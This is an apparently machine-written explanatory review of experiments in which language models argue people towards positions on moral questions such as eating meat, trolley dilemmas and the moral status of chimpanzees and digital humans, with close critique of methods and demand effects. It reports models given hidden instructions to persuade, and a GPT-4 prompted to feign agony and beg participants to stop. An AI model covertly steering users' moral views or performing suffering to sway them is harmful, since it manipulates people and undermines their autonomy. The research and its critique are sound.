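# Persuasion by language models on contested moral questions

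## What these experiments measure

Since about 2023, psychologists and political scientists have had language models argue with people about contested moral questions. Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The questions have included whether eating meat is wrong, whether people should be free to sell a kidney, whether it is right to kill one person to save several, what rights transgender people should have, and how much animals or digital minds matter morally. In most of these experiments, people's answers moved towards the model's side. It is harder to establish how far they moved, how long the change lasted and what caused it, largely because of how the experiments work.

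These experiments treat a person's moral attitude as the judgement they report of how right, wrong or important something is, usually on a numbered scale. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also relies on self-report, but infers general moral leanings from answers to 20 dilemmas. In ten of them a harmful act brings the better outcome overall, and in the other ten a similar act does not. Someone who rejects the harm in both sets leans towards deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. Someone who accepts it only when it brings the better outcome leans towards utilitarianism, which judges acts by the welfare they produce.

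### The standard procedure

Participants, usually paid members of online survey panels, begin by rating a moral question. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), for example, 53 people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral they found scenarios such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Most studies then randomly assign each participant to a persuasion group or to a control group, whose answers serve as the comparison. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should start out alike on average, in their opinions and in everything else.

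In the persuasion group, the model follows instructions, hidden from the participant, to argue one side. The conversation is short, with three rounds in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) and about six in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026), which studied support for transgender rights. The participant then answers the original question again, an arrangement psychologists call a pre-post design.

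Some teams fix the model's side in advance. Others have it oppose whatever the participant said first, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did with universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Teng and colleagues had the model argue for leniency when the first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, because part of the first answer was chance. When the model opposes the first answer, this effect, called regression to the mean, shifts ratings in the same direction as the model's arguments. A fair comparison therefore requires people or scenarios whose first ratings were equally extreme. In Teng and colleagues' study, the comparison scenarios started at about 5.5 on average and those on which the model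 argued for leniency at about 7.5, although they report that further analyses ruled out the problem.

Experimenters need a control group because people's answers change for many reasons besides argument. People reread the question and understand it differently, get bored, or think about the matter for ten minutes. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate these effects from persuasion. *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025) made such a comparison among 101 people who chatted with a model about eating meat.

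The control condition varies a good deal between studies. Velez and colleagues used a placebo conversation, in which the control group chatted with the model about impressions of autumn, an unrelated topic. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose...* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose topics included transgender people's access to restrooms, used a 30-second video as the placebo. Teng and colleagues used each participant as their own comparison, with a neutral chatbot discussing half of the scenarios.

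Crabtree and colleagues gave their control group nothing to do because they wanted to measure the effect of a conversation compared with no conversation. A campaign would need the same comparison to decide whether to pay for such conversations. Dropout was unequal as a result, with 12.2% of the persuasion group leaving during the first wave, against 1.5% of the control group. If the people who left were the ones the chatbot annoyed, the results from those who stayed would overstate its persuasiveness. The team reweighted the data in several ways to correct for this, and the results held. A placebo conversation reduces the problem by giving both groups similar work, but it doesn't hide from the persuasion group which answer the model is pushing.

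### From ratings to an effect

Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose 400 people rate how wrong it is to eat meat, from 0 to 100. The 200 who talk with a model arguing against meat average 40 before the chat and 52 after it, a rise of 12. The 200 who talk about autumn go from 40 to 43, a rise of 3. The persuasive effect is the difference in attitude between the people the model argued with and the comparison group:

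12 − 3 = 9 points.

To compare a nine-point effect on this scale with a half-point effect on a five-point scale, researchers divide each by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the first ratings on this scale have an SD of 30, the standardised effect is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30, which researchers report as "0.30 SD" or "d = 0.30".

Papers differ in which standard deviation they divide by. A person's second rating usually resembles their first, so changes in rating vary less than the ratings themselves. If the changes in the invented study have a standard deviation of 15, the same nine points become 0.60. In a real study, Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive chat moved attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations of the attitude index. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot,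 van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot disputed Covid-19 conspiracy theories. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.06 points out of 100 among people who knew they were talking with an AI, and rose by 0.82 in the control group. The difference is 7.88 points, and the reported d of 0.63 is consistent with dividing by the standard deviation of the changes, about 12.5 points. The second study's figure is nearly twice the first's, but that does not mean its chatbot was nearly twice as persuasive.

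Every such estimate also has some error because of who happened to take part. Researchers usually report this as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated experiments. For the 0.36 in Velez and colleagues, with 1,406 people, the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.41. With 50 people it would be several times wider. An average can also hide large differences between participants. In Ballot and colleagues, 12% of those who debated the openly artificial chatbot went from belief to scepticism, while many others barely changed their views.

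### Why moral attitudes might resist

Moral psychology gave good reason to expect these experiments to fail. Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that moral judgements generally come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards, mostly to defend the verdict they have reached. His best-known illustration is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Most people immediately say that it was wrong. They bring up inbreeding, then emotional harm, remember that the story rules out both, and end by saying they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is. Haidt and his collaborators called this moral dumbfounding. If moral judgements don't depend on reasons, rebutting the reasons should not change them.

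That inference goes further than Haidt did. In his model, people use moral reasoning mainly to influence *other people's* intuitions, so a skilled speaker can still change a listener's judgement by making them feel differently about the case. His theory makes it unlikely that people will often argue themselves out of a view, but it leaves more room for a language model to persuade them with vivid examples.

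A second line of work concerns moral conviction, the sense that one's view on an issue is a matter of fundamental right and wrong. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) says such views seem as obvious to their holders as 2 + 2 = 4. It describes an experiment in which students gave their opinion on torturing suspected terrorists and then, at least a day later, joined an online discussion where every other apparent member disagreed with them. Students with stronger moral conviction were better at resisting the majority, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength. The experiment tested conformity more than response to argument. Moral conviction also varies between people on the same issue, so one voter may hold a moral conviction about legal marijuana while another has only a preference. Many people may never have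 formed a conviction about kidney markets or digital minds, and they would not show the resistance that Novak and Skitka describe.

People also resist persuasion when they suspect the speaker's motives. Lyu and colleagues note that listeners who sense a hidden agenda may take a moral argument as an attempt to override their principles. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen and colleagues, 2015) explains that warning people about persuasion helps them resist it, because those who know it is coming prepare counterarguments, especially if they have time. Lyu and colleagues add that machines face two further obstacles. People think machines can't feel, while many regard the ability to feel as a qualification for moral judgement, and people often distrust advice from algorithms in general.

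### Why a machine might meet less resistance

Suspicion of motives could also make people less resistant to a chatbot than to a human campaigner, because the chatbot seems to want nothing. Lyu and colleagues presented this argument alongside the case for resistance, and Ballot and colleagues made it more specific. They expected people to feel less pressured by a machine, to worry less about losing face in front of it, and to rely on a mental shortcut that treats machines as neutral.

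Ballot and colleagues then found the reverse. Participants who knew they were debating an AI changed their minds less than those who believed the same model was a person. They also rated it as less neutral and as more of a threat to their freedom and standing. The topic was Covid-19, on which people may be unusually wary of machines, so the result may not hold for moral questions.

It does suggest that people believe chatbots are neutral, and could stop believing it. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this with 2,144 Americans who held what most economists regard as misconceptions, for instance about rent control or trade deficits. Before the chat, some of them read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). That figure is for economic beliefs, and the effect on moral beliefs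 might be larger or smaller. Still, most of the persuasive effect remained after the warning, so chatbots cannot be persuasive only because they appear neutral.

### Four explanations of a shifted rating

When a participant's rating changes, the simplest explanation is that the model's reasons convinced them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls this persuasion, as opposed to manipulation, because the listener gets reasons that they can inspect and reject. Some studies look for signs of persuasion by asking participants how far the model raised points they had not considered, a measure called perceived novelty.

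The person may instead have liked how the model treated them. Chatbots are patient and polite, and they restate a person's view before disagreeing with it. Researchers ask participants how respectfully the model treated them (perceived respect) and how well it understood their view (perceived understanding). According to Novak and Skitka, dignified treatment normally helps people accept decisions they dislike but does little or nothing for those with a strong moral conviction about the outcome, which is a reason to doubt this explanation.

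Deference means adopting the model's verdict because the model gave it, regardless of its reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, suggest that people may defer because advice offers "a cheap way to escape from a moral dilemma". Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn that researchers may attribute changes to a chatbot's arguments when they came from trust in the machine.

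The remaining possibility is that participants answered to suit the researchers. Demand characteristics are features of a study from which participants can infer what the researchers expect or hope to find. A demand effect is the part of a measured result that comes from participants responding to those features.

These explanations overlap with an older scheme, which Kelman (2006) summarises in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*. He distinguishes compliance (going along to gain approval) from identification (adopting a view because of one's relationship with whoever holds it) and internalisation (adopting it because it fits one's own values). Deference to a machine does not fit neatly into any of the three. More than one process may operate in a single chat, but they lead to different expectations.

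| Explanation | Ratings weeks later | Behaviour | If the model gives no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons convinced the person | Shift lasts while the reasons still seem good | Private choices change too, where habit and cost allow | Shift mostly disappears |
| Treatment won the person over | Shift fades with the memory of the chat | Little change once the chat is over | Shift survives if the model stays as attentive |
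| Deference to the machine | Shift lasts while the person remembers and trusts the verdict | Person follows specific advice, with little carry-over to other cases | Shift survives, since a verdict is enough |
| Demand effect | Shift disappears in a survey that seems unrelated | Change only where researchers can see it | Shift survives if the wanted answer is still obvious |

Removing the model's reasons and leaving only its verdict does not distinguish deference from a demand effect, because the verdict alone can show participants which answer the researchers have in mind as plainly as an argument does. A later survey can separate the two if participants do not connect it with the chat, a design called an obfuscated follow-up. Lyu and colleagues retested people after two weeks and interpreted the remaining shift as internalisation. But the same people were answering the same dilemmas in the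 same study, so they could have repeated an answer they thought the researchers wanted.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, tracked attitudes to legal kidney markets for 18 weeks after a chat with a chatbot. A change that lasts that long could rest on an argument the person remembers, or just on the memory of which side the chatbot took.

Behaviour is hardest to interpret when it doesn't change. A person may keep eating meat out of habit even after a model has convinced them that it is wrong, so an unchanged diet is only weak evidence that the model's arguments failed to persuade them. A changed diet that continues when no researcher is watching would be strong evidence against a demand effect.

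## Attitudes measured straight after the conversation

Most experimenters repeat the moral question as soon as the chat ends. This is inexpensive, few participants have dropped out by then, and nothing else has had time to influence those who remain. With random assignment, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the conversation changed people's answers. Persuasive effects usually shrink over time, so the immediate shift is a rough upper limit on the lasting one.

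A rating taken immediately after the conversation is much less useful for choosing between explanations, because good reasons, pleasant treatment, deference and a wish to help the researchers would all move it within minutes. Lyu and colleagues point out that a short-lived shift is hard to distinguish from compliance. A researcher who measures only once after the chat cannot tell whether the shift was short-lived. The pattern of answers can still help a little, since the explanations differ in which answers should shift and which people should shift most.

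### Chimpanzees and digital humans

In *Can AI persuade us that it deserves moral concern?* (July 2024), Carter Allen and the moral psychologist Lucius Caviola tested whether the language model GPT-4o could get people to care more about chimpanzees or digital humans. A digital human is a hypothetical future computer simulation of a person's entire body and brain. They recruited 400 Americans from the online panel Prolific, a sample that matched the country in age, gender and political leaning, and analysed the 397 who gave complete data.

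Every participant first read that a digital human would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as a biological one. They then compared both beings with a typical human on sliders from 0 to 100. On the main slider, they rated how bad it would be to harm each being, where 100 meant as bad as harming a typical human. The other sliders covered each being's capacity for suffering and its intelligence.

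Participants were then randomly assigned a being to discuss. They explained their harm rating in writing and were told they would talk with an AI about whether harming this being is as bad as harming a typical human. GPT-4o was instructed to persuade them that it is. In each of four rounds, they read a passage from the model and replied, and they were encouraged to object, ask questions or raise other considerations. Afterwards, they saw their original answers and were told to change only those on which their view had changed.

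| Being discussed | Rating | Before | After | Shift | Share of the distance to 100 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Badness of harm | 83.9 | 87.6 | 3.7 | 23% | 0.36 |
| Chimpanzee | Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 2.7 | 21% | 0.21 |
| Chimpanzee | Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 7.3 | 17% | 0.37 |
| Digital human | Badness of harm | 44.4 | 56.9 | 12.5 | 22% | 0.59 |
| Digital human | Capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 10.0 | 22% | 0.48 |
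| Digital human | Intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | 3.7 | 16% | 0.30 |

Allen and Caviola used the two groups as each other's controls, with no neutral-conversation group. People discussed either chimpanzees or digital humans with the model, then re-rated both. The model made no case for digital humans to the people who discussed chimpanzees, so the effect on ratings of digital humans is the change among people who discussed digital humans minus the change among people who discussed chimpanzees. The effect for chimpanzees is calculated the same way, with the groups swapped.

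Like a placebo conversation, this arrangement gives both groups similar work. The model also pushed both groups towards more moral concern, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes the effect of any generous mood the chats created.

The subtraction can also remove real persuasion. An argument that suffering matters in any kind of body would support concern for both chimpanzees and digital humans, so ratings of the comparison group may have moved for good reasons too. The published results leave out the comparison group's means, so readers can't judge the size of any such spillover. The researchers meant the subtraction to account for demand effects, but it cancels them fully only if participants' wish to please affects both ratings equally. Participants who have just spent four rounds discussing digital humans know which rating the study is about, so their wish to please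 may affect that rating more.

The values of d look large next to the raw numbers. First ratings of harm to digital humans had a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so a shift of 12.5 points is about 0.35 standard deviations. The same calculation for chimpanzees gives 0.17. The reported values of 0.59 and 0.36 make sense only if the researchers divided by the standard deviation of the changes instead. That standard deviation was probably smaller than usual, because people who could see their old answers had no reason to give a slightly different number by accident. Measured against the spread of first ratings, the digital-human chat had about the same effect as Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive chat (0.36), though the 0.35 has not had the comparison group's change subtracted.

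Ratings of harm to digital humans moved more than three times as far as ratings of harm to chimpanzees. Allen and Caviola note that many participants already rated harm to chimpanzees close to the maximum, which left less room for an increase. They also raise the possibility that people are more open-minded about digital minds than about animals, but the table supports the first explanation. On the harm question, the two conversations closed almost the same share of the remaining distance to 100, at 23% and 22%, and the shares for suffering and intelligence match about as closely. One study with one scale can't establish that persuasion works in proportion to the room left, but these figures give no reason to think that people are easier to persuade about digital minds than about animals.

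### Did people change their principles or their beliefs about suffering?

Participants had just read that digital humans would suffer exactly as biological humans do, but their starting ratings of digital humans' capacity to suffer averaged 53.7 out of 100. Many of them evidently didn't accept the premise.

Other experiments show the same reluctance. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a series in which Caviola and Ali Ladak asked people to imagine Emma, a colleague in the year 2200 who seems entirely human on a video call but turns out to be an AI. Although participants read that experts unanimously agree that Emma has real feelings, 70% of them credited an ant with more of an inner life than Emma. When she was described as a digital replica of a biological human, with every brain capacity that gives people feelings, her ratings rose only to about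 the level of the ant's.

GPT-4o sorted the participants' messages for the researchers after the experiment, and most of them concerned whether the being could suffer. If the 12.5-point shift arose mainly because the conversations convinced people that a digital human really would feel pain, then their view of a factual matter changed and their moral verdict followed. They may already have believed that harm is wrong because it causes suffering. The shift would still count as a change in moral attitude, since the reported verdict moved, but it would be less surprising than persuading somebody to give up a moral principle.

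Allen and Caviola found that, across all the answers, a participant's harm rating was 0.65 points higher for each extra point of capacity to suffer, but only 0.12 points higher for each extra point of intelligence. They also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the chat's effect on harm ratings might have passed through its effect on ratings of suffering. This indirect effect was 5.92 points for chimpanzees (95% confidence interval 3.40 to 8.50) and 0.60 points for digital humans (0.04 to 1.25).

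These figures are probably swapped. Ratings of harm to chimpanzees rose by only 3.7 points, so 5.92 would be more than the whole shift. That is possible if the conversation also lowered harm ratings by some other route, but nothing in the results suggests it did. As a rough check, digital humans gained 10.0 points on capacity to suffer, which at a slope of 0.65 predicts a rise of about 6.5 points in the harm rating, close to 5.92. The same calculation for chimpanzees gives about 1.8 points, nearer to 0.60. The interval that barely excludes zero also fits chimpanzees better, since the change in their rated capacity to suffer had the weakest statistical support in the table.

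If someone did swap the labels, nearly half of the shift in ratings of harm to digital humans accompanied a change in belief about their suffering. But the analysis still wouldn't show that the change in belief caused the change in harm ratings. Participants revised both ratings at the same point in the survey, so a person who had decided to raise the harm rating might have raised the suffering rating to be consistent.

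Intelligence ratings are a further reason for caution. GPT-4o's instructions were about the wrongness of harm, but of all the ratings of chimpanzees, intelligence rose the most, by 7.3 points. The averages are consistent with several explanations. The model may have mentioned research on what chimpanzees can do. People may also have come to think better of chimpanzees in general, or guessed that the study favoured chimpanzees and raised all their ratings.

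### Respect, understanding and new points

Participants also rated the model on scales from 1 to 7. They found it highly respectful and thought it had understood their views well, but they were more divided on whether it had made points they hadn't considered. Allen and Caviola ran a separate regression for each rating to see how far it predicted the change in a person's harm rating for the being they had discussed. The slope is the extra change in the harm rating associated with one more point on the 1-to-7 scale.

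| Rating of the model | Mean | SD | Slope | Points per SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived respect | 6.43 | 1.00 | 4.19 | 4.2 |
| Perceived understanding | 5.90 | 1.53 | 3.74 | 5.7 |
| Perceived novelty | 4.39 | 2.00 | 3.07 | 6.1 |

Respect has the steepest slope, but most people gave nearly the same respect rating, while novelty ratings ran across the whole scale. A one-point difference is therefore large for respect and small for novelty. Multiplying each slope by the standard deviation of its rating makes them comparable and reverses the order. A person one standard deviation above average on novelty raised their harm rating by about 6.1 points more than the average participant, compared with 4.2 points for respect.

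Neither order is well supported. Each converted figure has a standard error of nearly a point, so the gap between 5.7 and 6.1 is far too small to interpret, and even the gap between 4.2 and 6.1 could be due to chance. All three relationships are also weak. Taken separately, the ratings account for roughly 5%, 9% and 12% of the variation in how much people's attitudes changed.

There are more basic reasons not to read the slopes as causal effects. Participants gave the ratings after revising their answers, so the revisions could have influenced the ratings. Someone who has just changed their mind has good reason to say that the model made new points, while not being persuaded may lead others to feel that it failed to understand them. Some people also give high ratings to everything, including the researchers' favoured answer, which would produce all three slopes even if the model's manner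 and content had no effect.

The slope for respect is also hard to interpret because the average rating was so close to the top of the scale. With most people at 6 or 7, the slope depends heavily on the few who felt slighted, and it can't show how a brusque model would have affected everyone else. People who felt respected probably felt understood as well, and because each rating had a separate regression, its slope also reflects whatever it shares with the other two ratings.

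The regressions also seem to have pooled the two groups without controlling for which being people had discussed. Most people have probably heard fewer arguments about digital humans than about chimpanzees. If the digital-human group gave higher novelty ratings, and its harm ratings moved more for some other reason, novelty would predict the shift without causing any of it. The researchers put their data online, so this possibility would be easy to check. To settle the larger question, experimenters would have to randomly vary the model's tone and the content of its arguments.

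### How far the participants were obliging the researchers

Allen and Caviola thought demand effects had likely produced some or much of their result. The final question is one reason to agree, because showing people their old answers and inviting changes may suggest that the researchers want a change. Allen and Caviola planned to ask the same participants again about a month later to see whether the shifts had lasted. No results from that follow-up appear to have been published, so the figures cover only the answers people gave at the end of the survey.

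A later experiment by the same two researchers suggests that participants don't simply adopt whatever view a chatbot pushes. As Caviola reports it, people played an economic game with GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted to act as though it could feel. Participants could earn more money by "harming" the model. When they did, it described its agony at length and begged them to stop. When they held back, it expressed gratitude or relief. On a scale where 100 meant comparable to humans, their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 after.

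When GPT-4 acted out pain, the expected answer was hard to miss, but the rating rose by only about 6% of the distance to the top of the scale, compared with 22% when GPT-4o argued a case about the suffering of digital humans. Participants tended to treat GPT-4's display as pretence. The comparison is loose, because the models used different approaches and an existing chatbot is a harder case than a perfect simulation of a person. Caviola adds that the setting was artificial and the interaction brief. Still, the small shift is evidence against the idea that any short exchange with a model will produce a large change in reported attitudes when the same question is asked immediately afterwards.

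### Eating meat

People who accept an argument against eating meat have a reason to change what they eat, whereas the arguments about chimpanzees and simulated people don't require most participants to change anything they do. Karakaş and Jaeger, in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, had 101 people hold a brief, open-ended conversation about meat with ChatGPT-4o. They chose the subject because many institutions want people to eat less meat for environmental, health and animal welfare reasons. Before and after the chat, participants reported how committed they were to eating meat and how far they agreed with four common justifications for it, namely that it is natural, normal, necessary and nice.

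After the conversation, people reported a weaker commitment to eating meat and were less inclined to believe that it is necessary or natural. Their belief that it is normal or nice did not detectably weaken.

This pattern makes some sense if the model's reasons changed participants' minds. A chatbot can dispute the claim that people need meat by pointing to healthy vegetarians, and it can argue about what counts as natural. It has few arguments against the observation that most people eat meat, or against somebody's enjoyment of bacon. A participant who was just agreeing with everything would have conceded all four points. But the same pattern would also come from someone who wanted to help the researchers and had a sense of what was believable, because few people would claim that a ten-minute conversation had stopped them enjoying chicken.

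The effect may also be less selective than it looks. With 101 people answering twice, a study has a good chance of detecting only shifts larger than about 0.28 times the standard deviation of the changes. Beliefs that meat is normal or nice could have weakened by somewhat less than that without being detected. Showing that the two pairs of beliefs behaved differently requires comparing their shifts directly, not just finding that one pair passed a statistical threshold and the other didn't.

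The larger weakness is the lack of a control group. The researchers preregistered their design and analysis, which protects against picking out flattering results afterwards but doesn't make up for the missing group. They called the work a proof of concept, which is about all it can be.

It is also unclear how much of the change was moral. A person's commitment to eating meat might weaken because of the model's arguments about heart disease or carbon emissions. Necessity is the closest of the four justifications to a moral claim, since people more readily excuse a harm they think they can't avoid, but it is also a factual belief.

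### Trolley dilemmas among younger and older adults

The dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several come closer to isolating moral judgement, because the scenario fixes the facts. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Both choices kill one person to save five, but most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man. Many psychologists attribute this difference to a strong emotional aversion to killing someone with one's own hands.

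In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) put both dilemmas to 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 at Kobe University in Japan. Participants rated how appropriate the sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 6, and said how confident they were and how difficult they had found the judgment. An experimenter then reminded them aloud of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) typing out an argument for the opposite side from five angles. Participants read the text aloud and judged the case again.

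Tamura and colleagues counted a reversal whenever someone crossed the middle of the scale, which 32% did in the switch dilemma and 37% did in the footbridge dilemma.

| Dilemma | Judged the sacrifice appropriate at first | Reversed, younger adults | Reversed, older adults | Reversed, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 65% | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge | 27% | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The researchers had expected fewer reversals in the footbridge dilemma because, following Haidt, they reasoned that the judgement with the strongest feeling behind it should be hardest to argue away. Reversals were in fact slightly more common there, but the difference was well within chance. This is a weak test of the theory, because the researchers estimated that the study could reliably detect a difference only if the odds of reversing differed by a factor of about 3.45 or more.

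The footbridge result is still striking. Of the 130 participants, 95 began by rejecting the push, and 48 participants changed sides. Even if all 35 who had accepted the push were among them, at least 13 people must have gone from rejecting it to accepting it after reading a page of argument aloud. The true number is probably much higher. Tamura and colleagues suggest that people may be drawn to both sides from the start, in which case a counterargument needs only to strengthen an intuition they already have.

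Everyone on the same side of a dilemma saw the same recording, which couldn't answer objections or restate a person's view with sympathy. Any reversals the argument caused were therefore almost certainly not due to people feeling personally understood. The researchers think a live conversation might have been even more persuasive.

However, it is unclear how many of the reversals the counterarguments caused, because every participant saw one and no group simply answered twice. A move from 3 ("somewhat inappropriate") to 4 ("somewhat appropriate") counted as a reversal, and some people would make that move without any prompting. Because the model always opposed the first answer, regression to the mean could also account for some of the reversals. Tamura and colleagues compare their reversal rates with earlier findings that people give others' advice a weight of 20% to 30%. That comparison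 doesn't help, because the weight an average person gives to advice is a different quantity from the share of people who change sides.

The same doubt applies to the findings on who changed sides. People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change sides in both dilemmas, and less confident people were more likely to do so in the switch dilemma. One would expect this pattern if the argument persuaded the undecided, but also if there were no argument, because undecided people tend to answer near the midpoint of the scale and cross it from one answer to the next.

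General trust in AI did not predict who reversed, which would count against deference if people who defer to machines also tend to trust them. Tamura and colleagues conclude that participants seem to have judged the argument on its content, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. In the switch dilemma, the confidence interval is compatible with a person with one standard deviation more trust having about twice the odds of reversing. The questions were also about AI in general, and a person can distrust AI as a social force but still find a particular page of text authoritative. Tamura and colleagues also mention a possibility between weighing reasons and deferring, in which people check a chatbot's answer for obvious mistakes and accept it if it seems good enough.

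Older adults were somewhat more likely than younger ones to reverse their answers, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the switch dilemma, they also changed their ratings more than younger adults did, and this difference was statistically significant, even though they had been more confident in their first answers. However, the measure of change ignored direction, so it counted movement away from the model's position and simple inconsistency as well as persuasion.

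Tamura and colleagues' preferred explanation is cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to save mental effort. They had given every participant a full intelligence test on an earlier day. In the footbridge dilemma, people with lower scores reversed more often. The study's estimate implies that a score 15 IQ points lower went with about two and a half times the odds of changing sides. There was no such relationship in the switch dilemma, where the age groups differed most. If offloading explained the age difference, one would expect the relationship with intelligence to appear in the same dilemma.

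The older participants differed from the students in more than age. Only 12% of them had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of the students, so they may have found the demonstration more impressive. Also, because most people approve of pulling the switch, most participants in that dilemma heard arguments against sacrificing anyone. Earlier research suggests that such arguments appeal more to older people than to younger people.

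The setting can't have made it easy to ignore the model, either. An experimenter sat with each participant, repeated their answer to them and then had them read aloud why it might be wrong. The researchers explained only afterwards that the dilemmas had no correct answers and that the AI had not found anyone's judgement mistaken. The study could have shown how many of the reversals depended on ChatGPT's argument by including a second group that met the same experimenter, heard its own answers repeated and judged the dilemmas again without watching the video.

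## How participants' guesses about the study can produce a result

Participants in Tamura and colleagues' study reconsidered each dilemma with an experimenter beside them, and those in Allen and Caviola's study spent four rounds with a chatbot that openly favoured one answer. In either study, anyone who wanted to help the researchers could guess that they should change their rating. Whether people act on such guesses is a separate question, which the psychologist Martin Orne made famous in 1962. Orne noticed how much people will do if they think it is for science. When he asked for five push-ups, acquaintances who had agreed to do him a favour asked why, while people who had agreed to take part in a short experiment asked where to do them.

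Orne thought that participants try to be good subjects. They pick up clues from the advertisement, the instructions, the researchers' manner and the order of the tasks, work out what the researchers hope to show, and then help them show it. He called these clues demand characteristics.

### From a clue to a changed answer

A clue can bias a result only if a participant notices it, works out which answer the researchers want, and cares enough to give that answer. A person may realise that a study is about kindness to animals without knowing whether the researchers want a high number or a low one. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, summarises a framework by Corneille and Lush (2023) that distinguishes between knowing the hypothesis, wanting to comply with it, and having a way to comply.

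A participant who wants to help may report a higher number without believing it. The guess can also change what the participant believes. Corneille and Lush discuss the rubber hand illusion, in which someone strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and the person comes to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Some people may make themselves feel this because they guess that they are supposed to, and then report it honestly. In the same way, someone who guesses that they are supposed to feel sympathy for chimpanzees may picture a suffering chimpanzee until they do. This would be hard to distinguish from persuasion, because the person would give the same answer in private.

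Researchers' own expectations can affect results even if participants guess nothing about the study. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and his colleague Kermit Fode told some students that their rats came from a strain bred to run mazes well, and told others that theirs came from a dull strain. The rats were all ordinary and couldn't have guessed the study's purpose, but the supposedly bright ones did better, presumably because the students handled them differently.

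Rosenthal's effect is unlikely in most chatbot experiments because the software follows the same instructions for everyone in a group. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, note that Rosenthal considered automated experiments among the least likely to produce demand effects. Tamura and colleagues' study is an exception because an experimenter was in the room.

A demand effect depends on what participants think the researchers expect, and they can be wrong. Tamura and colleagues expected fewer reversals in the footbridge dilemma than in the switch dilemma. Their participants could hardly have guessed that, and more likely thought the researchers wanted them to change their minds in both.

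The economist Daniel Zizzo (2010) distinguished between the social pressure participants feel from an experimenter and the inferences they draw about what behaviour is appropriate. Participants in an online chatbot study feel little of this pressure but have plenty of reason to draw such inferences. If they answer a question, have a chatbot argue with them about it, and are then asked the same question again, they may reasonably conclude that they should give a different answer.

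Some participants don't care what the researchers want, and others resent it. Mummolo and Peterson describe earlier work on "negativistic" subjects, who do the opposite of what they think the researchers want. They also point out that experienced online participants tend to show smaller effects than newcomers, even though they should be best at spotting a hypothesis. This would be surprising if most of them were trying to help the researchers confirm it.

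De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, turned these steps into a model. In simplified form:

reported rating ≈ own view + responsiveness × guess.

A participant's guess runs from −1 (certain that the researchers want a low rating) to 1 (certain that they want a high one), with 0 for no idea. Responsiveness is the number of points a participant who was certain would move their rating toward what they think the researchers want. It is zero for participants who don't care what the researchers want and negative for those who move their rating the other way.

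In the invented study of meat eating, the people who heard the case against meat rated the wrongness of eating it at 52 out of 100 after the chat, and the people who discussed autumn rated it at 43. Suppose that responsiveness is 10 points in both groups. The first group has a fair idea of what the researchers want, with an average guess of 0.6, and the second has almost none, with an average guess of 0.1. Demand then adds 6 points to the first group's rating and 1 point to the second's, so the ratings that reflect their own views are 46 and 42. The researchers report a persuasive effect of 9 points when the true effect is 4.

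Random assignment does not prevent this, because the difference in guesses comes from the conversation itself.

### Telling participants which answer the researchers want

Researchers can't observe a participant's own view, but they can strengthen the participant's guess about the study and measure how much the answers change. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. Each participant did one of 11 standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger (the dictator game), making a risky investment, or alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes.

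In the mild version, some participants read that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, while others read that the researchers expected less. The average gap between the two groups was 0.13 standard deviations. If the two statements had equally large effects in opposite directions, each changed behaviour by only about 0.07 standard deviations. In the strong version, the researchers told participants "You will do us a favor if you" give more, or less, than usual. The average gap was then about 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across the tasks.

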